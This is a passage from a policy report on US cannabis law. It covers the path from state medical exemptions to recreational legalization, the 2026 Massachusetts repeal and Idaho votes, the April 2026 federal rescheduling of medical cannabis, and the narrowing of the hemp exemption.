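| Montana | 2004 | 2020 | 16 | Voters |
| New Jersey | 2010 | 2020 | 10 | Voters |
| Connecticut | 2012 | 2021 | 9 | Legislators |
| New Mexico | 2007 | 2021 | 14 | Legislators |
| New York | 2014 | 2021 | 7 | Legislators |
| Virginia | 2018 | 2021 | 3 | Legislators |
| Maryland | 2014 | 2022 | 8 | Voters |
| Missouri | 2018 | 2022 | 4 | Voters |
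| Rhode Island | 2006 | 2022 | 16 | Legislators |
| Delaware | 2011 | 2023 | 12 | Legislators |
| Minnesota | 2014 | 2023 | 9 | Legislators |
| Ohio | 2016 | 2023 | 7 | Voters |

The intervals range from 3 years in Virginia to 20 in California, with a median of 11. Counting Virginia from 2015 would raise its interval to 6 years and leave the median unchanged.

States that passed medical cannabis laws later took less time to legalize recreational use. The median interval was 16 years for the seven states whose medical laws date from 1996 to 2000, 13 years for the eight that passed theirs between 2004 and 2011, and 7 years for the nine that have done so since. But these medians exaggerate the change. No state legalized recreational use before 2012, so a state with a medical law from 2000 could not have an interval shorter than 12 years. A state that passed a medical law in 2018 is in the table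 only if it legalized recreational use quickly.

A fairer comparison counts every state with a medical exemption, including those that never legalized recreational use. Of the sixteen states that had an exemption before 2012, three legalized recreational use within ten years of adopting it, compared with seven of the thirteen that adopted one between 2012 and 2016. The interval therefore did shorten, during a period when Gallup found majority support for legalization every year.

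Voters legalized recreational cannabis in fifteen states and legislators did so in nine. The legislature put the question on the ballot in New Jersey and Maryland, and citizens did so by petition in the other thirteen. Vermont's legislature was the first to legalize, in 2018, but it did not allow sales until 2020. Illinois's legislature was the first to legalize possession and sale together.

No state has legalized recreational use without an earlier medical law. South Dakota came closest in November 2020, when voters approved medical and recreational measures on the same day, but the state supreme court struck down the recreational one because it covered more than one subject. Ohio voters could have legalized both at once in 2015, but they rejected the measure by more than 27 points. That vote is weak evidence that voters want a medical law first, because the measure would have reserved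 commercial growing for ten groups of investors who were paying for the campaign. The state's big newspapers also attacked the plan, according to the trade magazine Cannabis Business Times. Ohio's legislature passed a medical exemption in 2016.

### How medical businesses entered the recreational market

Most states that legalized recreational sales relied first on existing medical cannabis businesses. These businesses already had shops, crops and security systems, and state inspectors knew them, so they could start selling to all adults within months. A new company needed a license, a building, local approval and a harvest.

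Illinois legislators wrote this advantage into their 2019 statute. The roughly 55 medical dispensaries could apply to sell to all adults from January 1, 2020, and each could open a second shop. The licensed medical growers could supply them. The agencies that oversaw medical shops and growers also took on the recreational ones. Legislators also promised licenses to people from neighborhoods with many past cannabis arrests, but lawsuits and other delays kept the first of these new owners from opening a shop until late 2022, so the medical companies had the recreational market to themselves for almost three years.

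Ohio's medical cannabis operators needed more customers when a recreational measure came to a vote in November 2023. According to Cannabis Business Times, they had grown faster than their patient base and had an oversupply. The measure passed with 57.2 percent of the vote. Recreational sales began in August 2024 at existing medical dispensaries, and a single state agency now regulates both medical and recreational sales.

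New York's legislature legalized recreational cannabis in 2021, and regulators set aside the first retail licenses for people with cannabis convictions and their families. Most of the state's medical companies had to wait until the end of 2023, so they did not get the early market that those in Illinois got. This approach slowed the start of legal sales. Few licensed shops opened in the first year, while unlicensed ones spread through New York City.

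Medical cannabis companies also paid for legalization campaigns, with mixed results. In November 2022, Missouri and Arkansas voted on measures that medical cannabis businesses had largely financed and that would give them the first recreational licenses. Missouri's measure passed with 53 percent of the vote, and the state's medical dispensaries were selling to all adults within three months. Arkansas's measure failed with 44 percent, and some longtime legalization activists there opposed it because it favored the existing companies. Trulieve, Florida's largest medical operator, gave more than $140 million to the campaign for a 2024 measure that also failed.

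Louisiana legislators considered a smaller step in 2026, a pilot program to let adults buy cannabis from a limited number of existing medical facilities. The bill died when the session ended on June 1, according to a City of Los Angeles review of other states' laws. Louisiana instead made it a felony to consume cannabis near a school.

### The sixteen medical-only states

Sixteen states have a medical exemption but no recreational legalization: Alabama, Arkansas, Florida, Georgia, Hawaii, Kentucky, Louisiana, Mississippi, Nebraska, New Hampshire, North Dakota, Oklahoma, Pennsylvania, South Dakota, Utah and West Virginia. Many may not have had time to go further. Eight passed their medical laws in 2018 or later, including Georgia in 2026. Only Hawaii, New Hampshire and Louisiana have medical laws at least 11 years old, the median interval between medical and recreational legalization.

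Voters in five of the sixteen have had their say since 2022. The table gives percentages rounded to whole numbers.

| Date | State | For | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2022 | Arkansas | 44 | 56 |
| November 2022 | North Dakota | 45 | 55 |
| November 2022 | South Dakota | 47 | 53 |
| March 2023 | Oklahoma | 38 | 62 |
| November 2024 | Florida | 56 | 44 |
| November 2024 | North Dakota | 47 | 53 |
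| November 2024 | South Dakota | 44 | 56 |

The two Dakotas have similar politics, but their voters moved in opposite directions on recreational legalization. North Dakotans first rejected it in 2018, with about 59 percent against, and the opposition has shrunk at each vote since. In 2024 the measure lost by about 19,000 votes, according to Ohio State University's running record of drug ballot measures, *Drugs on the Ballot*. South Dakotans approved legalization with 54 percent in 2020, then rejected it by about 20,000 votes in 2022 and almost 50,000 in 2024.

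Party is the best single predictor of which states have legalized recreational use. Kamala Harris won nineteen states in the 2024 presidential election, and all but Hawaii and New Hampshire have legalized. Donald Trump won thirty-one, and only seven of those have legalized, all by voter initiative rather than through the legislature.

The ballot initiative therefore matters most in Republican states, where it lets voters bypass their legislators. Nine of the sixteen medical-only states have no working initiative process. Mississippi has had none since 2021, when its supreme court struck down both a medical cannabis measure that voters had passed and the initiative process itself. Even with an initiative process, voters in Arkansas, Oklahoma and the Dakotas rejected recreational legalization.

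New Hampshire has no citizen initiative either, so its voters can decide on recreational legalization only if the legislature proposes a constitutional amendment. In March 2026 the state House failed to take up such an amendment. Governor Kelly Ayotte opposes legalization and won another term that November. Party control explains less in Hawaii, where Democrats have run the state throughout the period. Its Senate has passed legalization bills, but its House has not passed them.

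Florida is the only state where a supermajority rule blocked recreational legalization. Constitutional amendments there need 60 percent of the vote, and the 2024 measure won about 56. Of the thirteen citizen initiatives that legalized recreational use in other states, only Arizona's reached 60 percent, by a small margin. The rule had already delayed Florida's medical exemption, which failed in 2014 with nearly 58 percent and passed in 2016 with 71 percent.

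Trump said he would vote for Florida's 2024 legalization measure, and Governor Ron DeSantis campaigned against it. High Times' *Massachusetts Marijuana Repeal* reports that a grand jury later found DeSantis's administration had "misappropriated" $10 million, and that a nonprofit director passed $4.75 million of it to the campaign against the measure. A new petition for the 2026 ballot fell short of the required signatures.

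A broad medical program might also remove the demand for recreational legalization, much as Kevin Zeese had feared in 1993. Oklahoma fits this idea best. Patient licenses were so easy to get there that the 2023 recreational measure offered most users little, and it did worse than any other state's measure in the table. But many Oklahomans may have voted no because of the trouble they had seen with the state's medical farms. The state also held the vote in a March special election, after signature disputes and court challenges kept the question off the November 2022 ballot.

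Other states fit the idea poorly. Michigan legalized recreational use in 2018 despite its very large patient registry. Florida has one of the largest medical programs in the country, and most of its voters still favored recreational legalization. South Dakota's shift against legalization after 2020 is consistent with the idea, because dispensaries opened for patients there between the first vote and the second. But support rose in North Dakota, which also had a working medical program.

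The November 2026 elections may soon show how much party control matters. In Pennsylvania, the House had passed a legalization bill and Governor Josh Shapiro supported legalization, but the Republican Senate blocked it. The cannabis magazine High Times reported the day after the election that Democrats believed they had won the state Senate, though some races were undecided. In Wisconsin, Democrats won the governorship and both chambers, and the new governor, David Crowley, had campaigned for full legalization. Wisconsin has only a low-THC law, so it could become the first state to legalize recreational use without first adopting a medical exemption.

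### The repeal vote in Massachusetts

Voters had reversed a cannabis reform once before. In 1990, Alaskans voted 54 to 46 percent to make possession a crime again, fifteen years after the state supreme court had protected it. An appeals court struck that measure down in 2003. But Alaska had no licensed shops in 1990, and Massachusetts was the first state to vote on closing a recreational market.

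The proposal, Question 8, would have ended licensed recreational sales on January 1, 2028, and banned growing cannabis at home. Adults could still have possessed an ounce without penalty, and the medical program would have continued. The petitioners had also filed a stricter version with the attorney general that would have capped the THC content of medical products as well, but they dropped it.

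Under the measure, recreational businesses could have applied for expedited medical licenses, whereas the usual conversion is from medical to recreational. The existing medical market had little room for them. In July 2025 Massachusetts had 388 recreational shops and 93 medical treatment centers, and by the late summer of 2026 medical sales for the year were $87.9 million, compared with $1.03 billion for recreational sales. Medical demand would presumably have grown, though, because Massachusetts lets doctors certify patients for conditions that are not on its list, so some recreational customers could have become patients.

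Nearly all the money for repeal came from one national group, Smart Approaches to Marijuana (SAM). Former White House drug policy adviser Kevin Sabet, former congressman Patrick Kennedy and commentator David Frum founded it in 2013. SAM wants to end commercial sales but says it does not want to jail users. Its political arm, SAM Action, gave the campaign more than $3.7 million of the nearly $6.5 million that both sides spent. At the end of August the campaign was outspending the cannabis industry by more than two to one, according to MJBizDaily's *Campaign to criminalize Massachusetts cannabis sales heavily outspending opposition* (2026).

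The repeal campaign argued that companies had made cannabis much stronger to sell more of it, and that this was causing psychosis in young people. It also warned about impaired driving. In *Ballot Question 8 would repeal recreational marijuana in Massachusetts*, by Boston television station WHDH, the industry's side replied that buyers would go back to untested products from illegal sellers. One owner said his company would not exist if repeal passed. The legal industry had by then produced about $2 billion in state and local taxes and 18,000 jobs.

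An established market is easier to campaign for than a proposed one. In 2016 the Massachusetts campaign for legalization could only predict jobs and tax revenue, and it won with 53.7 percent of the vote. In 2026 the opponents of repeal could point to shops that most voters had walked past, but they did not start their campaign until late June. Opponents also challenged the repeal petition before a state commission in January and July, and the commission rejected both challenges.

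An August poll by the University of Massachusetts Amherst and the television station WCVB found 55 percent against repeal and 33 percent for it. The November 3 vote went against repeal by a far wider margin. With about 91 percent of the vote counted, 1,827,530 people (75.6 percent) had voted no and 589,495 (24.4 percent) had voted yes. The governor and her council certified the state's election results on December 1.

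Question 8 almost certainly also missed a second threshold. Besides a majority, a Massachusetts initiative needs yes votes from at least 30 percent of everyone who casts a ballot, according to Ballotpedia's *Massachusetts Eliminate Recreational Marijuana Sales and Allow Limited Possession Initiative (2026)*. Turnout was 2,749,609, according to CBS News' *Near record-breaking number of people voted in 2026 midterm elections in Massachusetts* (2026), so repeal needed about 825,000 yes votes. It got around 650,000 if the uncounted ballots split like the counted ones.

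Sabet conceded but called the result "a pyrrhic victory for the industry." He stressed that more than half a million people had voted for repeal in one of the most Democratic states, in a bad year for conservatives. He also pointed out that legalization had lost many times at the ballot before it won. High Times, a pro-cannabis magazine, checked his list of early defeats and found that all of them had done better than Question 8. The lowest result was 26 percent, for Oregon's 1986 measure.

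Sabet is right that Massachusetts was a hard place to start. Even among Trump voters, only 48 percent supported repeal in the August poll, but they are a much larger share of the electorate in Montana or Missouri. The comparison with the early legalization campaigns is less convincing. Those campaigns lost when most Americans opposed legalization, and they gained support as opinion moved toward them. Repeal would follow the same path only if opinion now reversed.

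SAM's next target is Maine, where voters legalized in 2016 by less than one percentage point. SAM Action had put $2 million into a petition there. The petitioners missed the deadline for a 2026 vote and have until June 2027 to submit signatures for one in 2027. Their measure would repeal recreational legalization, keep the medical program and require the state to quickly move recreational companies into it. A similar petition in Arizona would also have kept medical cannabis, but its sponsors dropped it in May 2026.

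All three repeal proposals left the medical exemption in place, and even the best-funded opponents of legal cannabis did not ask voters to end it.

### Idaho's vote on ballot initiatives

Idaho has neither a medical exemption nor a low-THC law, and its legislators tried to keep voters from creating either. House Joint Resolution 4 would have amended the state constitution so that only the legislature could legalize marijuana, narcotics or other psychoactive substances. It also covered "prescribing" and "dispensing", so it would have blocked a medical initiative as well as a recreational one. Lawmakers sent it to the ballot in 2025 by votes of 58–10 in the House and 29–6 in the Senate.

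Clint Hostetler, a Republican co-sponsor of the amendment who had lived in California while it was legalizing, told KSL (*Marijuana on the ballot for the final time in Idaho?*) that "deceptive marketing, and emotional narratives" easily sway voters. Other supporters wanted to stop out-of-state money from paying for initiatives. Alexandra Caval, who leads a Republican women's group in southern Idaho, thought the amendment was unnecessary. She argued that a cannabis initiative would struggle to pass in Idaho anyway, and that the legislature could amend or repeal one that passed.

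That year's medical petition had already shown how hard the existing rules were to meet. Its organizers needed 70,725 valid signatures and got at most 58,024. They also needed signatures from 6 percent of registered voters in 18 of the 35 legislative districts but reached that share in 13, according to Spokane Public Radio's *Medical cannabis initiative fails to qualify for Idaho’s general election ballot* (2026). State officials referred some of the petitions to the police for possible fraud.

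About two-thirds of voters rejected the amendment, and it lost in every county. Turnout was about 734,000, and state officials certified the election later in November. The result is weak evidence of whether Idahoans want legal cannabis. Dave Ferguson, a voter in Boise, said in Idaho News 6's *People should be able to choose* that he was not necessarily for legalization but thought the decision should be "a people's choice."

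## Federal law comes to accept medical cannabis, 2013–2026

Nearly all the cannabis that forty states allowed remained illegal under federal law, and Congress never repealed that ban. Federal prosecutors first stopped enforcing it against most businesses that followed state law. Congress then stopped paying for enforcement against medical programs, and in April 2026 the Justice Department gave medical cannabis its own lawful status under federal law.

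### The Cole memo and the budget rider

After Colorado and Washington legalized recreational use in 2012, the Justice Department had to decide whether to sue them, prosecute their shops or stand aside. In August 2013 Deputy Attorney General James Cole sent prosecutors a memo with eight federal priorities, such as keeping cannabis from minors, keeping the profits from gangs and stopping shipments to other states. He wrote that state and local police should remain the main enforcers where a state regulated its market well enough to protect those priorities. Unlike the Ogden memo of 2009, which concerned only medical cannabis, Cole's memo also covered recreational sales, and it told prosecutors not to treat a business's size or profit motive alone as grounds for a case. But the memo could not be used as a defense in court, and any later attorney general could withdraw it.

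Congress gave medical programs firmer protection. In May 2014 the House voted 219 to 189 to bar the Justice Department from spending money to prevent states from carrying out their medical cannabis laws, after rejecting similar amendments six times since 2003. The measure became law that December as a rider, a condition attached to a spending bill. The rider lapses with the bill, so Congress has to keep renewing it. Congress enacted the current version in January 2026, according to Gibson Dunn's *DEA Downschedules State Medical Marijuana to Schedule III* (2026).

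The department at first argued that the rider protected only state governments, and it kept prosecuting growers and shops. The Ninth Circuit rejected this reading in August 2016, in *United States v. McIntosh*. It reasoned that a state cannot carry out a law permitting medical cannabis if federal prosecutors jail people for doing what the law permits. The department therefore could not spend money prosecuting anyone who fully complied with state medical law. The judges also warned that the conduct was still a crime, and that if Congress restored the funding, prosecutors could bring charges for acts up to five years old.

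The rider has never covered recreational use. In June 2015 the House rejected, 206 to 222, an amendment that would have protected all state cannabis laws. It passed such amendments in 2019 and 2020, but they never became law. A Colorado shop that sold both medical and recreational cannabis thus had a statute protecting its medical sales but only a memo protecting its recreational sales.

Attorney General Jeff Sessions withdrew the Cole memo on January 4, 2018, three days after recreational shops opened in California. He had also asked congressional leaders to drop the rider, but Congress renewed it. Medical businesses therefore kept their protection, while recreational ones now depended on the views of their local U.S. attorney. In Massachusetts, where the first recreational shops would open ten months later, U.S. Attorney Andrew Lelling said he could not promise anyone immunity.

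No wave of prosecutions followed. Senator Cory Gardner, a Colorado Republican, held up Justice Department nominees until President Trump assured him that the government would leave Colorado's industry alone. Sessions's successor, William Barr, said he would not go after companies that had relied on the memo. The difference between a statute and a memo mattered to lawyers and lenders, but sixteen of the twenty-four recreational states legalized after the memo was rescinded.

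Neither protection changed how cannabis businesses were taxed. Congress had added section 280E to the tax code in 1982, after a Minneapolis dealer persuaded the Tax Court to let him deduct the costs of selling cocaine, amphetamines and cannabis. It denies ordinary business deductions to anyone trafficking in a Schedule I or II drug. A cannabis shop can subtract what it paid for its stock, but not its rent or wages. Suppose a shop sells $1 million of cannabis that cost it $600,000, and spends $300,000 on rent and wages. An ordinary shop would pay the 21 percent corporate rate on its $100,000 profit and owe $21,000. Under section 280E, the cannabis shop pays that rate on $400,000 and owes $84,000.

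Medical dispensaries paid this penalty, as recreational shops did. When the Supreme Court declined to hear a Colorado dispensary's tax case in 2021, Justice Clarence Thomas wrote that federal policy "simultaneously tolerates and forbids local use of marijuana."

### A new test of accepted medical use

President Biden ordered a review of cannabis's schedule in October 2022, and on August 29, 2023, the Department of Health and Human Services recommended moving cannabis to Schedule III. Health officials found that cannabis ranked far below heroin, cocaine and oxycodone on measures such as overdose deaths and emergency visits, even though many more people used it.

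The health department set aside the DEA's demand for large controlled trials, which had kept cannabis in Schedule I since the 1990s. It asked instead whether licensed practitioners had widespread experience with the drug under state law, and whether credible evidence supported at least one use. It counted more than 30,000 practitioners authorized to recommend cannabis to over six million registered patients. It found credible support for using cannabis to treat pain, nausea and vomiting, and loss of appetite caused by illness.

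The state exemptions thus produced much of the evidence for a federal one. States had passed them in defiance of a federal finding that cannabis had no accepted medical use, and after twenty-five years the number of doctors and patients involved was a reason to reverse that finding. In April 2024 the Justice Department's legal advisers called the DEA's older test for medical use "impermissibly narrow."

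The following month the department proposed moving all cannabis to Schedule III (DEA, *Schedules of Controlled Substances*, 2024). Nearly 43,000 people and groups commented, about 70 percent of them in favor, according to Mondaq's *Law And Politics*. The hearing on the proposal stalled in January 2025, and the DEA's only administrative law judge retired that July. On December 18, 2025, President Trump signed an executive order directing the attorney general to complete the rescheduling as quickly as possible. The order covered both recreational and medical cannabis, according to Westword's *The Feds Just Rescheduled Medical Marijuana*, but the Justice Department acted first on medical cannabis.

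### The order of April 2026

DEA's *Schedules of Controlled Substances* (2026) moved two categories to Schedule III: FDA-approved drugs that contain cannabis, and cannabis in any form covered by a state medical license. All other cannabis stayed in Schedule I. Acting Attorney General Todd Blanche announced the change on April 23, 2026, and it took effect five days later.

Rescheduling a drug normally requires a scientific evaluation by the health department, a published proposal, public comment and, if someone requests one, a hearing. Blanche avoided these steps by using a clause of the Controlled Substances Act, 21 U.S.C. 811(d)(1). Under that clause, if a treaty in force in 1970 requires the United States to control a drug, the attorney general places it in whichever schedule "he deems most appropriate" for meeting the treaty, without the usual findings or procedures. Blanche relied on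 the Single Convention on Narcotic Drugs of 1961, which obliges its members to limit cannabis to medical and scientific purposes. The treaty thus has its own medical exemption, and Blanche gave that limit as his reason for confining the order to medical cannabis.

The DEA had used the clause once before for a cannabis product, when it put the newly approved CBD medicine for epilepsy in Schedule V in 2018. Using it for a whole state-licensed industry is much more ambitious. Cannabis was already under the strictest federal controls, so opponents can argue that no treaty required the government to loosen them. Blanche answers that Schedule III, with some added rules, also satisfies the treaty, and that the clause lets him choose among the schedules that do. He also had to address a 1977 ruling on NORML's rescheduling petition, in which a federal appeals court held that the DEA must sometimes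 consult health officials even under this clause. Blanche thought the plain text did not require consultation, but he pointed out that the 2023 recommendation met the requirement anyway.

Some of the added rules are little more than formalities. For example, the treaty calls for a government agency to buy the entire cannabis crop, so each registered grower sets a nominal price, and the DEA buys the harvest at that price and sells it back for the same amount plus a fee.

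A dispensary, grower or distributor gets federal status by registering with the DEA. Its state medical license counts as conclusive proof that state law authorizes it, and the DEA must register it unless that would conflict with the public interest or the treaty. If the state suspends the license, the federal registration lapses too. Businesses that applied within 60 days, by June 26, could keep operating while they waited.

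Patients need only a state certification signed by a practitioner, not a prescription in the ordinary federal sense. Thirty years after Proposition 215, federal law thus accepted a doctor's recommendation in place of a prescription.

The federal exemption has no list of qualifying conditions because it depends on the seller's license and the state's own paperwork, so each state determines how wide it is. An Oklahoman whose doctor approved cannabis for poor sleep qualifies just as a cancer patient in a strict state does, and a legislature that adds a condition to its list also widens the federal exemption. Blanche defended this reliance on the states by finding that their systems, taken as a whole, protected public health and kept cannabis out of illegal markets. State programs have matured since Colorado's critical audits of 2013, but Blanche's finding covers the bad programs as well as the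 good ones.

The order did not make dispensary products approved medicines. Gibson Dunn pointed out that a separate federal statute still forbids selling unapproved drugs, although the FDA has rarely enforced it against state-licensed sellers.

The tax change was the largest benefit for most businesses. Section 280E covers only drugs in Schedules I and II, so it no longer applies to state-licensed medical sales. The shop in the example above would owe $21,000 instead of $84,000. Blanche also encouraged the Treasury to consider relief for earlier years.

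### The incentive to call sales medical

Federal law now treats cannabis sold under a medical license as a Schedule III drug, but the same product sold under a recreational license is still in Schedule I, and its seller still pays the tax penalty. A shop with both licenses can therefore raise its after-tax profit by recording more of its sales as medical.

Customers may gain as well. Most states already exempt medical cannabis from some or all of their cannabis taxes. Two days after the order took effect, lawyers predicted in National Law Review's *Will States with Adult-Use Marijuana Programs See a Renewed Surge* (2026) that dispensaries would pass on part of their federal savings, and that the wider price gap between medical and recreational cannabis would bring people back to medical cards.

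Some evidence suggests that businesses want medical status. In spring 2026 California changed its rules so that a business can switch its license between recreational and medical at any time instead of only at renewal, according to Mondaq's *What California Operators Must Do After Rescheduling*. Legal 500's *Recent DEA Rescheduling Policies That Seem To Mar Earlier Marijuana Gains* (2026) reports that nearly 7,000 state licensees had applied to the DEA by October 30, about a fifth of all active cannabis licenses. But an existing medical dispensary would apply whether or not it meant to relabel anything, and only about 40 of the applicants were in Arizona, which has a large recreational market.

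If customers were relabeling themselves as patients, Colorado's patient registry should start to grow again. It had just over 50,000 patients in the spring of 2026, less than half as many as when the state voted to legalize. Denver's medical store licenses had fallen from 152 in April 2022 to 83, and most of the remaining stores also sold recreational cannabis, according to CBS News' *Colorado business owners say marijuana reclassification could create new opportunities*. The city was issuing no new medical licenses. So far the evidence consists of applications, rule changes and predictions, which show a motive for relabeling but not a shift in sales.

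The DEA has also made relabeling harder. On October 30 the Justice Department announced the first registrations, for more than 900 dispensaries in Alabama, Florida, Mississippi, South Dakota, Texas, Virginia and West Virginia, none of which had licensed recreational shops operating. At the same time the DEA moved to deny an application from a dispensary in Minnesota, where businesses can hold both medical and recreational licenses. Angell (2026), in *DEA Refuses To Approve Marijuana Businesses*, described this as a refusal to register operators in certain states with dual licensing. Legal 500's *DEA Guidance Raises Hard Questions For Applicants In Dual Use States* (2026) treated it as an open question whether the agency would register anyone in those states.

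In guidance issued that week, the DEA also told applicants to trade only with registered businesses or with others that had applied by June 26, and gave them until November 29 to rearrange their supply chains. A supplier could no longer qualify with a state medical license alone. Gillian Schauer, who heads the association of state cannabis regulators, warned in *DEA's Approach To Marijuana Rescheduling Is Creating Deep Uncertainty* (2026) that many states would have too few growers, manufacturers and dispensaries to support either a federally registered market or a separate state one. State operators sued, arguing that the DEA had rewritten the April rules without public notice or comment.

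Federal officials seem to have seen that a medical exemption could also protect recreational sales, and to have tried to prevent that. If they succeed, a shop in a recreational state may have to choose between medical and recreational customers, and most shops would have little reason to give up recreational customers, the larger group.

### The hearing on all cannabis and the court challenge

If all cannabis moved to Schedule III, section 280E would no longer apply to recreational shops either, so the tax reason for relabeling would disappear. Recreational sales would still be illegal under federal law, because Schedule III drugs are lawful only for medical use and research.

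A new hearing on that proposal opened on June 29, 2026, and ran into July. The DEA argued for the change and admitted seven outside participants, all opposed to it. The agency interpreted "interested person" to mean only someone whom rescheduling would harm, although it had let some supporters take part in the earlier proceeding under the same definition. NORML, whose 1972 petition began the argument over rescheduling, was among the groups that objected.

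On September 29 the judge, Derek Julius, suspended the case to consider a new report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. The auditors had found that the FDA lacked formal procedures for evaluating drugs and recommending schedules. National Law Review pointed out that they did not conclude the FDA's work on cannabis was wrong. Julius admitted the report but refused to reopen the hearing, which had already produced more than 2,500 pages of testimony, according to Legal 500's *The Week In Weed* (2026).

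Angell (2026) reported in *DEA And Marijuana Rescheduling Opponents File Final Briefs In Hearing* that both sides had filed their last briefs by November 6. The case was still pending in the second half of the month. The head of the DEA can reject the judge's opinion, as happened in 1989. This time the agency itself is asking for rescheduling, so the courts are more likely to block it than the DEA is.

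Opponents have challenged the April order in the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. Smart Approaches to Marijuana, the group that later paid for the repeal campaign in Massachusetts, filed the first petition on May 4 with a drug-testing trade group. Indiana, Nebraska and Louisiana filed the second, though Louisiana withdrew. The third came from a coalition that included doctors, a treatment provider and MMJ International Holdings, a company developing cannabis medicines through the FDA's ordinary approval process. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Challenge And DEA Hearing Put Federal Cannabis Rescheduling* says they share a procedural argument, that the department had no right to skip public comment and a hearing.

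The challengers had filed their main arguments by November 25. Legal 500 reported that the schedule both sides proposed makes final briefs due on February 19, 2027, so a ruling before the spring is unlikely. The order remains in force in the meantime. If the court strikes it down, medical businesses would again depend on the budget rider, and the tax penalty would return.

### The hemp exemption

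In the 2018 farm bill, Congress created an exemption that was not limited to patients and did not require anyone to approve users. The bill removed hemp from the federal ban and defined it as cannabis with no more than 0.3 percent delta-9 THC, the usual form of THC, by dry weight. Supporters had spoken of fiber, grain and CBD, and a laboratory could check whether a crop qualified.

Manufacturers soon found ways to meet the definition and still sell an intoxicating product. Some converted CBD from hemp into delta-8 THC, a close chemical relative of delta-9 THC that the limit did not cover. Others sold hemp flower rich in THCA, which turns into THC when heated. And because the limit was a percentage of weight, a four-gram gummy could contain 12 milligrams of delta-9 THC, more than a standard serving in many recreational states. In 2022 the Ninth Circuit ruled that delta-8 products made from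 hemp fit the statute's wording, and that if this was a mistake, Congress would have to correct it. Gas stations and smoke shops sold intoxicating hemp products even in states with no medical exemption.

In November 2025, Congress voted to close the gap as part of a spending bill. The new definition of hemp counts all forms of THC and allows 0.4 milligrams per container, a thirtieth of what that one gummy could hold. An industry group estimated that about 95 percent of hemp cannabinoid products would not meet it, according to High Times' *Trump Just Delayed the Hemp Ban*. Products over the limit become marijuana again, in Schedule I. Congress has kept renewing the medical rider since 2014, but it voted to narrow the hemp exemption after only seven years. One likely reason is that companies selling gummies at gas stations attracted less sympathy than patients did.

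The industry still won a delay. The restrictions were due to start on November 12, 2026, but in September Congress postponed most of them to December 11, keeping the original date only for compounds that the cannabis plant cannot produce. Mondaq's *A Temporary Reprieve For Hemp-THC Products* (2026) reports that the Senate voted 61 to 32 to reject an attempt to remove the delay. The December deadline still stood at the end of October, when Representative Morgan Griffith of Virginia hoped to attach a bill regulating hemp products to a budget measure before the restrictions took effect.

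## Whether the medical exemptions caused recreational legalization

If the medical exemptions caused recreational legalization, then without them it would have come later or in fewer states. This could be true even if the exemptions weren't the main cause and nobody intended the result. Suppose Colorado would have legalized in 2018 without its exemption. Since it legalized in 2012, the exemption would have brought legalization forward by six years.

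Nobody can observe a country in which Proposition 215 failed, so all the evidence on this question is indirect.

### Why the order of the laws proves little

All 24 states that legalized recreational use already had a medical exemption. Forty of the fifty states now have one, so most of the legalizing states would have had one even if the two kinds of law were unrelated. But the chance that 24 states picked at random would all be among those forty is about 1 in 1,900. The two kinds of law clearly go together, but this may be because the same states wanted both.

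Americans have long supported medical use much more than full legalization. *Public Opinion and America's Experimentation with Cannabis Reform* (Hudak and Stenglein, 2020) reports that support for medical use never fell below 84 percent in CBS News polls from 2014 on, and reached 91 to 94 percent in Quinnipiac's polls of 2017 and 2018. About two in three Americans then supported full legalization. *The Evolution of Marijuana Politics in the United States* (Vann, 2019) reports that around 2000, nearly three-quarters supported medical use and fewer than a third supported legalization.

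If support for both medical and recreational use rises over time, medical use will win a majority many years earlier. Voters would then pass the medical law first whether or not it made the recreational one any likelier. The Network for Public Health Law's *Cannabis and the 2020 Election* similarly attributes the order to the different social values people place on the two uses. It adds that a medical program lets a state refine its rules before taking on a larger market, which would be a modest causal effect.

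A medical exemption was also not enough by itself to cause recreational legalization. When Barack Obama took office in January 2009, thirteen states allowed medical use and none allowed recreational use, according to Third Way's *America's Marijuana Evolution*. Eight years later, 28 states allowed medical use and eight allowed recreational use. The exemptions had led to no recreational legalization in any state for more than twelve years after Proposition 215, so something else must have changed around 2010.

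The ideal test would compare states that narrowly passed a medical measure with states that narrowly rejected one, since such states would otherwise be much alike. Hardly any such pairs exist from the late 1990s, when, as Ferraiolo notes, medical initiatives succeeded against the federal government's wishes.

### Five ways the exemptions may have helped

The drug policy researchers Beau Kilmer and Robert MacCoun, whom Vann cites, have proposed five ways in which medical laws made recreational legalization easier. The laws showed that ballot initiatives could change the rules on supplying cannabis, and they helped people think differently about the drug. They produced evidence that campaigners could use to calm fears, and they created an industry that the public could see. They also showed that the federal government would let states collect tax on cannabis.

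Before 1996, cannabis ballot initiatives had a poor record. Californians rejected a measure to remove the penalties for personal use by about two to one in 1972, and Oregonians rejected legalization in 1986. After Proposition 215 passed, seven more states adopted medical laws within four years. Voters passed seven of the first eight medical laws, according to *Marijuana expands into 3 more states but nationwide legalization remains unlikely*, a 2018 PBS article by marijuana policy researchers. In *Direct democracy, policy diffusion, and medicalized marijuana*, Rugeley, Frendreis and Tatalovich (2021) argue that the early adoptions had to come through direct democracy because that was how one state's success could encourage initiatives in others. They also argue that initiatives matter most where state politics would otherwise block a bill.

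Campaigners for recreational legalization learned from this, and some of the same donors paid for both kinds of campaign. The campaigners had this proof from 1996 on, but they kept losing for years. Vann lists seven recreational measures on state ballots from 2000 to 2010, and all failed. From 2012 to 2016, eight of eleven passed. Campaigners used the same method in both periods, so the main change was probably in the voters.

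Initiatives may also have influenced legislators. *Selling Cannabis Regulation* argues that a successful initiative in one state can lead legislatures elsewhere to act, as happened after the first medical votes. By June 2025, 20 of the 39 states with medical programs had created them through the legislature, according to Ballotpedia's *History of marijuana ballot measures and laws*. The researchers writing for PBS expected recreational laws to "hit a wall" because all but one had come from the ballot. Eight more legislatures legalized in the next five years, but no state has legalized since 2023.

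It is harder to test whether medical laws changed how people thought about cannabis. Hudak and Stenglein write that millions of Americans have found relief with cannabis and that tens of millions know someone who has. They also cite a 2018 poll in which only 9 percent of respondents chose cannabis as the most harmful to health of four substances, about half as many as chose sugar. High school students came to see less risk in cannabis between 2002 and 2012, according to *Safety and Toxicology of Cannabinoids*. This evidence fits the idea that patients made the drug seem less threatening, but it would look the same if people had become less worried about cannabis for other reasons.

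Vann's study of newspapers provides a little more evidence. He collected 6,680 articles on marijuana from 1990 to 2016, most from local papers, and used a computer program to classify their topics and tone. In general coverage, the odds that an article was negative were about a third lower if it mentioned patients. But only 12 percent of all articles mentioned patients, while far more discussed tax revenue and money. Newspapers had mostly stopped presenting legalization as a question about sick people by the time voters approved it.

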